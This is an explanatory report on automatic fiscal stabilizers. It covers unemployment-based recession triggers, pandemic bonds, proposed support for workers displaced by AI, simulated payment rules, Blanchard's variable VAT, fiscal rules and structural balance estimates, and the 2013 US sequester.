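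A trigger that reacts to small changes starts support sooner but is more likely to start it when there is no recession. Waiting for certainty takes too long, because the National Bureau of Economic Research, the private body that dates American recessions, usually announces a recession several months after it begins. The experts GAO interviewed favored triggers based on unemployment because employment figures come out sooner than output figures.

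Martin Feldstein, a Harvard economist, proposed a trigger based on the number of jobs in late 2007. Congress would pass a tax cut at once, but it would take effect only if total payroll employment fell over three months. It would end when employment began to rise or had returned to its earlier level. Claudia Sahm, who had been an economist at the Federal Reserve, proposed one based on unemployment in 2019. If ū(t) is the average national unemployment rate over the latest three months, her trigger is

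ū(t) − lowest ū of the previous 12 months ≥ 0.5 percentage points.

If the three-month average has been as low as 3.6 percent during the past year, for instance, support begins when it reaches 4.1 percent.

Both triggers work quickly in a sharp downturn. The March 2008 jobs report, three months into the recession, showed that employment had fallen over three months. In 2020, Feldstein's trigger would have been faster than Sahm's. The figures published on April 3 showed that employers had cut 701,000 jobs in March, more than they had added in January and February together. Sahm's measure was then about 0.3 and didn't pass 0.5 until the April figures came out on May 8. Averaging over three months protects against noise, but in this case it delayed the trigger by five weeks.

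GAO concluded that Sahm's trigger would generally have started support near the beginning of each of the last three recessions. She chose the half-point threshold by studying past recessions, which weakens this evidence, and GAO cautioned that nobody knows how well it will predict new ones. The next signal came in July 2024, when the measure reached 0.53. It stayed above the threshold in August and September, then fell to 0.43 in October. No recession followed that year, and output kept growing. The rise in unemployment seems to have come partly from more people starting to look for work, not just from people losing jobs. Employers were still adding jobs, so Feldstein's trigger would have stayed off.

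Feldstein's measure has its own weakness because the government revises the payroll count heavily. In August 2024 the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that there had been 818,000 fewer jobs that March than it had reported. The national unemployment rate changes little after publication, but state rates change a lot. Extended Benefits uses the figures available at the time, which is probably the only workable choice, since a state can hardly ask people to repay a year of benefits after the data are revised.

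The harm from a false alarm depends on what it triggers. Thirteen more weeks of unemployment insurance cost little when few people are out of work for that long, though they would raise unemployment slightly if the 0.28-point estimate is right. Because the trigger measures unemployment, that increase would help keep the extension in effect. A payment to every household, by contrast, costs the same whether or not a recession follows. GAO accordingly found no single trigger that suits every program.

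### When to stop, and where

A statistic that works well for starting support can work badly for ending it. If unemployment jumps from 5 to 9 percent and stays there, Sahm's measure falls back to zero in little more than a year, because it compares current unemployment with recent averages, which by then are also 9 percent. If used to end support, it would fail even sooner than the look-back in Extended Benefits. Similarly, Feldstein's plan would have ended its tax cut in early 2010, when employers began adding jobs but unemployment was still close to 10 percent. Total employment fell again that summer, largely because the Census Bureau let its temporary workers go, and this could have restarted the tax cut for a reason unrelated to the economy.

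Sahm avoided this by using a different condition for ending her proposed household payments. Payments that continue into a third year go on until unemployment is no more than two percentage points above its level at the first payment. A condition based on the level of unemployment can distinguish a plateau from a recovery, although choosing two points is a judgment about how much unemployment to tolerate.

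One of the eight factors GAO lists under its four principles is that benefits should phase out gradually as the economy recovers. Extended Benefits instead ends for everyone in a state at once, so if two neighbors lose their jobs ten weeks apart, the first may receive 13 weeks of extra benefits and the second only three.

GAO also says that aid to state governments should reflect how hard the downturn has hit each of them. A state trigger does this well, and it can respond when an oil bust or a hurricane damages one part of the country. But state figures are less reliable than national ones, and a national recession reaches some states late. Until 1981, Extended Benefits also had a national trigger, which switched the program on everywhere when the national insured unemployment rate reached 4.5 percent. GAO has proposed a compromise for Medicaid, which the federal government and the states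 pay for jointly. The federal share would rise after two consecutive months in which at least 26 states had a smaller share of their population employed than a year earlier, based on three-month averages, so a slump confined to one region would not trigger the increase.

### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

A trigger can also be set so strictly that it fails to pay out in an emergency. In 2017 the World Bank sold $320 million of pandemic bonds to private investors. The investors received high interest in return for the risk that some or all of their money would go to poor countries if an epidemic met certain conditions. The conditions were strict because so much depended on their wording. For a coronavirus, at least twelve weeks had to pass after the outbreak began. Deaths had to reach set numbers, including at least 20 in a second country, and cases in the eligible countries had to be growing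 fast enough.

The World Health Organization learned of the first cases on December 31, 2019, and called the outbreak a pandemic on March 11, 2020, but the bonds didn't meet their conditions until mid-April. They and some related insurance contracts then released about $196 million for 64 countries. The twelve-week wait lasted until late March, and an epidemic that doubles every week grows about four-thousandfold in that time. The growth condition delayed payment further. It also relied on confirmed cases, which are scarce in a country that can't afford many tests.

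The bonds also paid nothing for the Ebola outbreak that killed more than 2,000 people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo between 2018 and 2020, because too few people died in a second country. A separate pool of cash, which officials could release at their discretion, helped pay for the response. The bonds' conditions were strict because investors would have charged more for looser ones. A government that runs its own unemployment insurance doesn't face that constraint, so it can accept more false alarms in order to pay out faster.

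### Support for workers displaced by AI

In 2026 lawmakers and others began to propose similar support for people who lose their jobs to AI. On October 23, Senator Ron Wyden released a draft of the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, which expands a 2025 bill. The *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025 Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Senator Bennet, 2025) gives the earlier bill's thresholds. A state would qualify for extra weeks of benefits by meeting any one of the conditions in the first row below, and for more weeks as unemployment rose.

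| Condition | Extra weeks |
|---|---|
| State or national unemployment of at least 5.5%; or a rise of at least 0.5 points in the national rate above its low of the previous 12 months; or an insured rate of at least 5% | 13 |
| Unemployment of at least 6.5% | 26 |
| Unemployment of at least 7.5% | 39 |
| Unemployment of at least 8.5% | 52 |

All the unemployment rates in this table are three-month averages, and the half-point rise is essentially Sahm's trigger. Press reports on the new bill differ from the table on the top tier. Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, reports that benefits could last 52 weeks at 8.5 percent unemployment, compared with up to 26 now. In the 2025 version, the 52 weeks came on top of at least 26 weeks of regular benefits, for a total of at least 78. Either the new bill is less generous or the reports leave out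 part of the total.

The 2025 version would have fixed much of what went wrong in 2012 and 2020. It dropped the look-backs, so a state with steady unemployment of 9 percent would keep its extra weeks. It also let people finish their granted weeks even after their state's program closed, removed the compulsory 13-week gap, and had the federal government pay the whole cost. The insured rate would include people on Extended Benefits, but the summary doesn't list people on temporary emergency programs, who made up much of the gap in 2020.

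These corrections have drawbacks. National unemployment was above 5.5 percent from the summer of 2008 until early 2015, so the lowest tier would have stayed on in every state for more than six years. The July 2024 signal would also have started 13 weeks of extra benefits nationwide when unemployment was a little over 4 percent.

Blake noted that Wyden's draft was unlikely to pass a Republican Senate. The Democrats have since won both houses of Congress, according to *The First 10 Things Congress Should Do for Working Families* (Harris, 2026), but President Trump could still veto the bill.

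None of the thresholds in the table distinguishes AI displacement from a recession. The unemployment rate rises by the same amount whether an employer has lost its customers or replaced its staff with software. Wyden's draft does add an AI-specific program, Transition Wages, for displaced workers who retrain. Blake reports that it would pay them for up to 26 additional weeks. But the Senate Finance Committee's announcement of the program, *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026), contains no statistic or test for identifying these workers. OpenAI's proposal for "adaptive safety nets" has the same problem, because it would also tie support to job losses from AI.

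A statistic that triggered payments for job losses caused by AI would have to distinguish them from those caused by a recession. In a recession, output falls and layoffs spread from construction and manufacturing to most other industries. If AI were the cause, output might keep growing while jobs disappeared in a few occupations, such as customer service or bookkeeping. A trigger could in principle combine output with employment by occupation, but household surveys reach too few people in any one occupation to give a reliable monthly figure for each state. Asking employers why they cut jobs would be simpler. But once money depended on the answer, workers would want their employer to blame AI, and an employer that had to pay toward the program would want to blame something else. Many firms might also choose to automate during a recession, and then the job cuts would have no single cause.

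It may be better to ignore the cause of job losses. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* favors reducing the harm from losing a job "for any reason". The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) starts from the view that the pace and scale of AI job losses are uncertain, and that this is no excuse for failing to help workers now. An ordinary unemployment trigger fits that approach if enough people lose their jobs to raise the rate sufficiently. In a labor force of 170 million, 500,000 newly unemployed office workers would add only 0.3 percentage points to the unemployment rate, too little to set off Sahm's trigger, even if some towns had lost their largest employer.

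Unemployment insurance also misses people whom AI prevents from being hired, because they have no recent wages to support a claim. The 2025 bill would have given many of them a separate allowance of $250 a week for 26 weeks, and longer when unemployment was high. Permanent job losses are harder to deal with. If some occupations never recover, a trigger based on the level of unemployment may keep payments going for years, while one based on a rise in unemployment will end them while the jobs are still gone. Longer benefits would not replace those jobs, and Monroe (2026) argues in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* that displacement on a very large scale would require other policies.

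## A payment rule simulated through 2008 and 2020

Thirteen more weeks of unemployment benefits cost little compared with the trillions of dollars Congress spent in the last two recessions. Dynan and Elmendorf estimated what output, unemployment and inflation would have been in both recessions if an automatic rule had sent households monthly payments in place of the broad stimulus laws.

### How the rule works

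The payments resemble the pandemic stimulus checks, which varied with household size and shrank at higher incomes. If u(t) is the national unemployment rate in month t, payments begin in the first month when

u(t − 2) − u(t − 5) ≥ 0.5 percentage points.

The two-month delay allows time to publish the figure and send the money. May's unemployment rate, for example, comes out in early June, and the payment arrives by the beginning of July. The rate five months before the first payment becomes the base rate for the whole slump. Each month the government then pays out

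(u(t − 2) − base rate) × GDP ÷ 12,

where GDP is the latest estimate of the economy's output at an annual rate. Payments stop when u(t − 2) falls below 5 percent.

Suppose unemployment is 6 percent, the base rate is 4 percent and GDP is $30 trillion. Unemployment is two points above the base rate, so payments run at 2 percent of GDP, or $600 billion a year. This month's payments total $50 billion, about $150 per American. By Okun's law, a rule of thumb linking unemployment to output, each extra point of unemployment goes with a 2 percent loss of output. Output is therefore about 4 percent too low, and the payments equal half the shortfall. Dynan and Elmendorf also tested a doubled version, which would pay $100 billion this month.

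The rule can start payments when unemployment is already below the level at which they stop. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports a rate of 4.0 percent for November 2026. If the rate reached 4.5 percent by February, payments would start even though it was still below the stopping level. The same thing happens in the 2020 simulation, where a 4.4 percent rate starts payments. A real law would have to specify how long payments could continue while unemployment was below the stopping level.

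The two economists report that the rule would have started payments only twice in the past quarter-century, in the two recessions they study. But unemployment rose from 4.6 percent in July 2001 to 5.3 percent that October, which should have been enough to start payments then too. The rule would not have started payments in July 2024, when Sahm's trigger was met.

### What the simulation assumes

Dynan and Elmendorf started with the economy's actual path, subtracted the estimated effects of the stimulus laws, and added the rule's payments month by month. Each payment lowers unemployment a little, which reduces later payments. They also left the 2008 bank and mortgage rescues in place, because no general payment could have replaced them, and assumed the Federal Reserve would have acted as it did.

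The simulation uses the Congressional Budget Office's estimate of the effect on spending. A dollar paid to households raises output by 83 cents in total, mostly in the same quarter, so the $50 billion payment above adds about $41 billion. For the lockdowns of spring 2020, the simulation uses 49 cents. The figure returns to 83 cents by mid-2021, and households later make up half of the missing spending. A 1 percent increase in output lowers unemployment by half a percentage point, spread over three quarters.

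The assumption about prices matters most for the pandemic results. While output is below potential, meaning what the economy can produce without rising inflation, extra demand raises output without changing inflation. The first 1 percent of output above potential adds one point of inflation, and each further percent adds five points. Dynan and Elmendorf also assume that any percentage point of demand that doesn't become output becomes inflation. If demand exceeds potential by 3 percent, the first two points therefore add one point to output and one to inflation, while the third adds only 0.17 to output and 0.83 to inflation. Output ends up 1.17 percent above potential, and inflation is 1.83 points higher.

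### What the rule would have changed

| Total cost | Laws Congress passed | Rule | Doubled rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slump after 2008 | $1.3 trillion | $2.8 trillion | $4.4 trillion |
| Slump of 2020 | $5.1 trillion | $1.9 trillion | $3.3 trillion |
| Both | $6.4 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $7.7 trillion |

In the simulation of the 2008 recession, payments start in July 2008, climb to an annual rate of 4 percent of GDP by the summer of 2009, stay near that level until late 2011 and end only after mid-2015. The gain is modest for an extra $1.5 trillion. Unemployment at the end of 2010 is 9.0 percent instead of 9.5 percent, which means roughly 750,000 fewer people are out of work. Inflation doesn't change, because output stays below potential throughout.

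The rule would also have been more aggressive than its designers intended. Okun's law links a five-point rise in unemployment to a 10 percent loss of output, but Dynan and Elmendorf report a shortfall of only 4.3 percent for late 2009. Payments at 4 percent of GDP would have matched nearly the whole shortfall instead of half of it. Any formula that estimates lost output from unemployment can be wrong in this way.

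In the pandemic simulation, payments start in May 2020 and end in March 2022. Core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, stays under 4 percent instead of peaking near 6, but jobs recover more slowly. Unemployment is 8.5 percent at the end of 2020, compared with the actual 6.8, and 5.5 percent a year later, compared with the actual 4.2. The gap at the end of 2021 is about two million more people out of work.

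The doubled rule does better. Unemployment falls almost as fast as it actually did, inflation is no higher than under the smaller rule, and the rule still costs $1.8 trillion less than Congress spent. Timing explains much of the difference in spending. The American Rescue Plan, which became law in March 2021 when output had largely recovered, cost about $1.86 trillion, nearly as much as the smaller rule would have paid in two years.

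But the saving depends on Congress passing nothing else, and the rule can't guarantee that. President Trump floated checks of $5,000 in September 2026. They would require borrowing about a trillion dollars and would risk overheating the economy, according to Irwin (2026), in *The macroeconomics of $5K checks*. At November's rates of 4.0 percent unemployment and 3.7 percent inflation, the rule would pay nothing, but legislators could still send the checks. Dynan and Elmendorf acknowledge that politicians may prefer to pass new laws because they get credit for them.

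### How far inflation depends on the supply curve

The lower inflation in the simulation is partly an assumption. Dynan and Elmendorf set the steepness of their supply curve so that pandemic stimulus explains about half of the excess core inflation in late 2021 and 2022. Their reasons were that job vacancies rose by more than 50 percent during 2021, a sign that demand was pressing against limited supply, and that the San Francisco Fed also attributes roughly half of the increase in inflation to demand. But the economy has rarely run so far above potential, so nobody can be confident about the curve's shape there.

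They therefore repeated the exercise with slopes one-tenth as steep. Demand that exceeds potential by 3 percent then raises output by about 2.3 percent and inflation by only 0.7 percentage points. They also tried smaller and larger effects on spending.

| Pandemic results | Actual | Main version | Half the spending effect | One and a half times the effect | Flatter supply curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
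| Unemployment, end of 2021 | 4.2% | 5.5% | 5.2% | 5.6% | 6.0% |
| Core inflation, end of 2022 | 5.2% | 3.3% | 4.7% | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| Total cost | $5.1 trillion | $1.9 trillion | $1.7 trillion | $2.1 trillion | $2.2 trillion |

With the flatter curve, the rule lowers inflation at the end of 2022 by 0.7 points instead of 1.9, and it leads to more job losses. If the flatter curve is right, the enacted laws produced a fast recovery with little added inflation, and replacing them with the rule would have been a mistake unless the extra debt mattered more.

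### Whether households spend the money

Ramey (2025), in *Do Temporary Cash Transfers Stimulate the Macroeconomy?*, concluded that one-time payments in the United States, Singapore and Australia probably gave little or no stimulus. In 2008 the US government sent out about $100 billion, mostly from May through July. Household income jumped, but consumption hardly moved. Earlier studies of individual households had suggested that people spent 50 to 90 cents of each dollar within months. If that were right, consumption without the payments would have collapsed in the summer and then mostly recovered in the fall, just as Lehman Brothers failed. Ramey and two colleagues found this implausible. They estimated that people spent 30 cents of each dollar, all of it on motor vehicles. The relative price of vehicles rose by 1 percent, which discouraged other buyers, so each dollar paid out added less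 than 20 cents to output. At that rate, the $50 billion payment in the example would add less than $10 billion.

Payments to veterans after the Second World War suggest the opposite. The government returned surplus money from a wartime life insurance fund on dates unrelated to recessions. The largest payment, in January 1950, averaged about $2,500 in 2025 dollars. *The Macroeconomic Effect of Stimulus Checks* (Guerreiro, Hazell and colleagues, 2026) used these and some Social Security payments to estimate that each dollar raised consumption by about a dollar within six months and by more than two dollars within a year. Its advantage over Ramey's method is that it doesn't require guessing how a recession would have gone without the checks. But most of the evidence comes from a very different economy decades ago, and families in 1950 may have had more purchases they had been putting off.

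The 83 cents lies between these estimates, and the values tested in the table don't extend to either one. One test for the earlier slump also looks wrong. With half the spending effect, Dynan and Elmendorf report unemployment of 9.7 percent at the end of 2010, higher than the actual 9.5 percent, even though the payments are larger than in the main version. If the enacted laws also had half their assumed effect, the rule's advantage should shrink, not reverse. The figures would make sense if only the rule's effect were halved.

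The rule would also differ from a single check because it could pay every month for years. *The Micro and Macro Effects of Government Household Transfers* (Ramey, 2026) notes that people should spend more of a lasting payment than of a one-time one, but may also work less. A study of American lottery winners found that each extra dollar of yearly unearned income lowered earnings by 50 cents. Payments that everyone expects to end with the slump would probably reduce work less.

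### Congress moved first

In March 2020 Congress passed the CARES Act, worth $1.7 trillion by the budget office's estimate, without waiting for the unemployment figures. The March rate, published a week after the law, was only 4.4 percent. Based on the figures available at the time, the rule would have paid about $15 billion in May. The April rate of almost 15 percent would have raised the June payment to about $200 billion, or $600 for each American. The three actual rounds of checks ranged from $600 to $1,400 for an individual, according to Taylor (2021). Under the rule, families who lost their pay in late March would have waited more than two months for substantial help beyond what the existing stabilizers provided.

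Dynan and Elmendorf think Congress is unlikely to act as quickly as it did in 2020 unless something as dramatic as a pandemic causes the slump. But Congress also acted faster than the rule would have in 2008. President Bush signed the first stimulus law on February 13, and most of the checks had gone out by July, when the rule would have made its first payment. The rule would have done better later, when Congress provided too little for too long after 2009 and too much in 2021. A law could let Congress start the payments early and let the formula set their size and end date.

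### When weak demand is not the cause

The rule treats any sharp rise in unemployment as a sign of too little spending. But after a jump in oil prices, unemployment and inflation can rise together, and extra money then pushes prices up further. Unemployment rose from 4.6 percent in October 1973 to 5.1 percent in January 1974, so the rule would have begun paying in March 1974, when consumer prices were already rising by about 10 percent a year. The payments would also have been hard to stop, because unemployment did not fall below 5 percent again until 1997. They might have brought unemployment below 5 percent sooner, but only by adding to inflation.

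In *Fiscal policy as a stabilization tool* (2024), Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the IMF, tries to measure how often a trigger would lead to this mistake. He attributes 60 to 80 percent of the variation in unemployment over two years to temporary shocks, which usually affect demand, but only 10 to 25 percent of the variation in output. Unemployment is therefore the better trigger, though a good part of its movement still has other causes. The method also misclassifies some events, such as the pandemic, a temporary shock that mainly hit supply.

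Dynan and Elmendorf suggest that a future trigger could include inflation. If the formula had subtracted half a point from the unemployment gap for each point of inflation above 2 percent, it would have paid nobody in March 1974, when the gap was half a point and the subtraction would have been about four points. But it would also have paid nothing a year later, when inflation was still high and unemployment was above 8 percent. Blanchard (2023) points out in *Thoughts on fiscal versus monetary policy as stabilization tools* that protecting people from a slump and managing total demand are different goals. In an energy shock he would consider compensating workers or subsidizing energy, which a general payment formula can't do.

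### A sales tax that pays back its debt

Blanchard (2025), in *Fiscal policy as a stabilization tool*, proposes triggered stabilizers, which he calls quasi-automatic. His main example is a variable rate of value-added tax (VAT), a sales tax that businesses collect at each stage of production. The United States has no such tax, but European countries rely on it heavily. In his simulation, the rate falls by two percentage points for each 1 percent that output is below potential. This gives shoppers a reason to buy before the rate goes back up, especially when they are buying long-lasting goods. He calculates that a three-point cut for one year lowers the cost of owning such a good for that year by about 10.5 percent.

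He also wants the stabilizer to leave no lasting debt. If x is the support it gives, as a percentage of GDP, his formula is

x = a(u − u\*) − bD,

where u\* is the estimated normal unemployment rate, D is the debt the stabilizer has built up, and a and b are positive constants. The last term keeps taxes slightly higher until that debt is gone. For this to work, b has to exceed the interest rate minus the economy's growth rate. If that difference is 1 percent a year and b is 5 percent, debt worth 4 percent of GDP shrinks to 2.7 percent in ten years. Without the term it grows to 4.4 percent. Dynan and Elmendorf's rule has nothing comparable, so each slump adds to the national debt.

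Even this design can be expensive if it treats a lasting rise in unemployment as a slump. Let k be the share of each year's surprise that officials add to their estimate of normal unemployment. If we ignore the repayment term and assume that interest and growth rates are equal, a permanent one-point rise in unemployment adds a(1 − k)/k percent of GDP to the debt, which is 9 percent when a is 1 and k is 0.1. Raising k to 0.5 cuts this to 1 percent, but the rule then soon treats a long slump as normal and withdraws support, much as the look-back in Extended Benefits does.

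A tax cut also helps shoppers only if stores lower their prices. When France cut the VAT on restaurant meals from 19.6 to 5.5 percent in 2009, restaurant owners kept more than half of the benefit and customers got about 14 percent, according to research that Monacelli (2024) cites in *Discussion of O. Blanchard*. Prices respond more to VAT increases than to cuts, so a temporary cut could leave prices higher after it ends. Monacelli adds that a rule may weaken the incentive to buy now. A government can announce that a tax cut will end in December, but if the tax rate depends on unemployment, households have to forecast unemployment to know when the rate will rise.

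Blanchard doesn't expect rules of this kind to cope with a financial crisis or a pandemic, which he thinks require discretion. Dynan and Elmendorf tested their rule on the 2008 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic, so their results provide little evidence about ordinary recessions, where Blanchard thinks such rules work best.

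## Rules that cap deficits, debt and spending

Unemployment benefits, food aid and automatic payments to households make a government borrow more in a slump. A fiscal rule limits borrowing, so it can work against these payments. *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils* (Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) counts 122 economies with at least one such rule at the end of 2024, more than twice as many as in 2000.

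### Four kinds of limit

A hypothetical country illustrates how each kind of rule works. It has a GDP of $1,000 billion and debt of $600 billion, and its government collects $400 billion and spends $420 billion. GDP then falls by 5 percent to $950 billion. Revenue drops to $375 billion and unemployment benefits push spending up to $430 billion, so the deficit rises from 2 to 5.8 percent of GDP.

| Kind of rule | Example of a limit | What it demands after the fall in output |
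|---|---|---|
| Debt rule | Debt of at most 60% of GDP | Debt was at the limit and is now 63.2% of GDP before any new borrowing, so the government has to start reducing it |
| Budget balance rule | Deficit of at most 3% of GDP | $26.5 billion of spending cuts or tax rises |
| Expenditure rule | Spending growth of at most 3% a year | Nothing, because spending has grown by only 2.4% |
| Revenue rule | Revenue of at least 40% of GDP | $5 billion of new taxes |

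The budget balance rule is the harshest here, and the $26.5 billion figure is too low, because the cuts would reduce output and revenue further. The expenditure rule doesn't require cuts to offset lost revenue, which is its main advantage in a slump. But it also doesn't stop a government from cutting taxes and borrowing to cover the gap. Debt rules and budget balance rules are the most common, and more than 100 countries use each. Countries have 2.8 rules on average, so a government can point to whichever one it is meeting.

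### The structural balance

A limit on the actual deficit is tightest when the economy is weakest. Many countries therefore limit the structural balance, which is an estimate of what the budget balance would be if output were at its potential. Let B be the actual balance as a percentage of GDP, without one-off items such as bank rescues. Let G be the output gap, and let ε be the number of points by which the balance changes when the gap changes by one point. The structural balance is

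S = B − εG.

Deficits are written as negative numbers, as is the output gap when output is below potential. Suppose a country has a deficit of 5 percent of GDP, ε is 0.5, and economists judge that output is 4 percent below potential. Then S = −5 − 0.5 × (−4) = −3, a structural deficit of 3 percent. If they judge that output is only 2 percent below potential, the same budget has a structural deficit of 4 percent.

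Before 2024, the EU required a euro country with high debt to bring its structural deficit down to 0.5 percent of GDP, normally by half a point a year. The government would therefore face five years of tightening under the first estimate and seven under the second.

### How wrong the estimates were around 2008

Nobody can observe potential output, and before the financial crisis economists estimated it too high. Kangur, Kirabaeva and colleagues (2019), in *How Informative Are Real Time Output Gap Estimates in Europe?*, compared the IMF's same-year estimates of the gap between actual and potential output in euro-area countries with its later ones. On average, the IMF raised its estimates of the gap by more than 1 percent of potential output, with the largest revisions for 2005 to 2008. Economies that had seemed to have room to grow had been overheating. Between 1994 and 2017, the IMF's same-year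 estimates never showed France or Italy producing above potential. A rule that allows deficits when output is below potential will nearly always allow one if it relies on such estimates.

The European Commission had the same difficulty. Darvas's *Mind the gap (and its revision)!* reports that the Commission's May 2008 estimates for 2007 and 2008 were "hugely revised" within a year, and that even in calmer years the typical revision was 0.5 to 1 percent of potential output. *Análisis de la posición estructural de las administraciones públicas en tiempo real* (Burriel, González-Díez and colleagues, 2020) examined the structural balance itself in 14 EU countries and the United Kingdom. It found that the Commission's first figures for 2003 to 2007 were too favorable by an average of 1.22 percent of GDP, more than two years of the normal adjustment.

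The two groups of economists disagree about the cause. Kangur and colleagues blame the judgment of IMF staff and forecasts that missed recessions, and find that data revisions played only a minor part. Burriel and colleagues find that data revisions explain most of the error. Both may be right, because the structural balance includes the actual deficit, which statisticians also revise, while the output gap does not. If so, a better model of potential output would have corrected only part of the error.

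Oksanen (2019), in *New Output Gap Estimates for the Euro Area and Elsewhere*, objects that a later revision doesn't prove the first estimate wrong, because it also reflects what happened afterwards, including the policies governments chose. The possibility that policy affects later estimates is more worrying for the years after 2008. Heimberger and Kapeller (2016) argue in *The performativity of potential output* that the Commission added to the pressure for cuts when it lowered its estimates of potential output in those years. A lower estimate makes the output gap smaller and the structural deficit larger. If the cuts prolong the slump, the next estimate may be lower still.

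Burriel and colleagues found almost no average revision to the Commission's structural balance figures from 2008 onward. This is reassuring about the data, but less so about this feedback. If the Commission's method treats a long slump as a permanent loss of capacity, its early and later figures contain the same error, and comparing them would not reveal it.

### Europe tightens

The 3 percent limit on deficits and the 60 percent limit on debt date from the Maastricht Treaty of 1992. A country that breaks either can face an excessive deficit procedure, in which the other governments set it a deadline and can eventually fine it. They have never fined a country for an excessive deficit. When France and Germany were over the limit in November 2003, the finance ministers put the procedures on hold.

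In principle, the rules leave room for an ordinary recession. Claeys, Darvas and Leandro (2016), in *A proposal to revive the European fiscal framework*, consider a country with a structural deficit of 0.5 percent of GDP, 2.5 points below the 3 percent limit. If the deficit grows by 0.7 points for each point that output falls below potential, it reaches the limit when output is about 3.6 percent below potential. Judging by the past, a gap that large occurs once in 22 years in the ten core countries of western Europe, but once in six years in Spain, Portugal, Greece, Ireland and Italy.

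In 2009 the EU encouraged governments to spend more, and most did, but they reversed course while unemployment was still high. The European Fiscal Board's *Assessment of EU fiscal rules* (2019), by the EU's independent budget advisers, found a large procyclical tightening in 2011–2013. Discretionary fiscal policy in the euro area was procyclical 63 percent of the time in 2011–2018, up from 17 percent in 1999–2010. In the later period, new taxes and benefit cuts also canceled much of what the built-in stabilizers gave households. Governments under an excessive deficit procedure tended to cut public investment, especially if they had been investing a lot.

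Analysts disagree about how much the rules were to blame for this. Bruegel (2018), a Brussels think tank, argued that the rules contributed to excessive austerity, and that weak compliance or enforcement in the good years had left many countries with too much debt. Claeys and colleagues (2016), also at Bruegel, put more of the blame on forecasts. In spring 2012 the Commission expected the output gap to improve in five of the six largest EU countries, so tightening didn't look procyclical. When the improvement didn't come, the EU gave most countries that were missing their targets more time, but it didn't call for stimulus, even from countries that could afford it.

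Some tightening had little to do with the EU limits. Germany went from a structural deficit of 2.2 percent of GDP in 2010 to a surplus of 0.8 percent in 2014, far more than the rules required. Greece, Ireland and Portugal could no longer borrow at affordable rates and would have had to make cuts anyway. The rules probably mattered most for the countries in between, which could still borrow but were over the limit.

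### American states

The balanced-budget rules that led American states to make cuts after 2008 mostly apply to day-to-day spending, so states can still borrow for roads and buildings. Sheiner and Ng, in *How Stabilizing Has Fiscal Policy Been?*, estimated the direct effect of taxes and spending on economic growth from 1980 to 2018. State and local taxes fell in downturns, which helped, but cuts in purchases more than canceled the benefit, so the federal government provided all the stabilization.

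The net effect of state budgets was only "very mildly procyclical" on average, probably partly because states have reserve funds and borrow for construction. That is weaker than one might expect under balanced-budget rules, but it still means that state budgets gave no support in a typical downturn. A state can't easily fix this alone, because a larger reserve fund requires its legislators to leave money unspent for years.

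### Whether the rules restrain debt

Advanced economies with stronger fiscal rules tend to keep closer to their deficit limits. Alonso and colleagues scored each country's rules on an index covering features such as their legal basis, monitoring, enforcement and flexibility. In advanced economies, each additional point was associated with a smaller overshoot of the deficit limit, by about 0.5 percent of GDP. They found no statistically significant link in emerging and developing economies.

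Governments with fiscal rules may borrow less for reasons other than the rules. Voters who dislike debt tend to elect governments that adopt strict rules, and those governments would have borrowed less anyway. In *Do Fiscal Rules Cause Better Fiscal Balances?*, Caselli and Reynaud (2019) tried to isolate the effect of rules by using their spread among neighboring countries. A neighbor's rule makes a government more likely to adopt one, but it shouldn't otherwise affect that government's budget. They found that simply having a rule made no measurable difference to the budget balance, although well-designed rules still improved it. The method can't fully rule out other causes, because neighbors also share recessions and worried lenders.

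Compliance with deficit and debt limits is poor. Between 2004 and 2024, countries exceeded their deficit limits 47 percent of the time and their debt limits 44 percent of the time, according to Alonso and colleagues. Not all of these were violations, because some limits apply only to a future year. The European Fiscal Board noticed that governments seem to aim for the edge of what the EU tolerates, so even a limit that works may lead some careful governments to move closer to it.

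In 2020, about 90 percent of countries with deficit limits exceeded them, typically by about 4 percent of GDP, according to the IMF study *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils* (Davoodi, Elger and colleagues, 2022). Alonso and colleagues, using an updated database with more countries, put the share at over 80 percent. The EU, Germany and many others had suspended their rules, so the limits hardly restricted the emergency response.

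Davoodi and colleagues found that countries that had stayed closer to their deficit limits in earlier years gave more support in 2020, even after accounting for differences in debt. The pattern was similar in 2009 but not statistically significant. But five years after the pandemic began, about 40 percent of advanced economies and 60 percent of emerging and developing ones were still running deficits above their limits.

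### The US sequester

Most of these limits let the government decide what to cut. The Budget Control Act of 2011 made the cuts themselves automatic. Republicans in Congress had refused to raise the legal limit on federal debt without large spending reductions. The act raised the limit, capped annual appropriations for ten years, and assigned a twelve-member committee to find at least $1.2 trillion more in savings. If Congress hadn't passed such a plan by January 2012, cuts called a sequester would begin a year later.

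The act fixed the size of the cuts by arithmetic:

1. Start with $1.2 trillion and subtract 18 percent for the interest that lower debt would save. This leaves $984 billion.
2. Divide by the nine years from 2013 to 2021, which gives about $109 billion a year.
3. Take half from defense and half from other programs.
4. Exempt Social Security, Medicaid, food aid and some other benefits, and limit the cut in Medicare, the health program for older people, to 2 percent.
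5. In 2013, cut the remaining programs by a uniform percentage. From 2014, lower the caps on appropriations instead, so that Congress could choose what to cut within them.

The automatic cuts were supposed to be so unattractive to both parties that they would agree on something better, but the committee gave up in November 2011. Congress then postponed the start by two months and reduced the first year's cuts by $24 billion. On March 1, 2013, President Obama ordered the remaining $85 billion in cuts, which reduced defense appropriations by 7.8 percent and most other appropriations by 5 percent. Unemployment was about 7.5 percent, but the formula for the cuts did not depend on it. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the cuts would reduce employment by the equivalent of 750,000 full-time jobs by the end of the year.

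Congress then undid most of the sequester. Air traffic controllers began taking unpaid leave on April 21, which delayed flights, and within a week Congress had voted to let the aviation agency move money from elsewhere. Preschools and laboratories got no similar relief that spring. Congress later passed four laws that eased the cuts more broadly, each for two years.

| Law passed in | Years covered | Increase in the caps |
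|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 2014–15 | $63 billion |
| 2015 | 2016–17 | $80 billion |
| 2018 | 2018–19 | $296 billion |
| 2019 | 2020–21 | About $320 billion |

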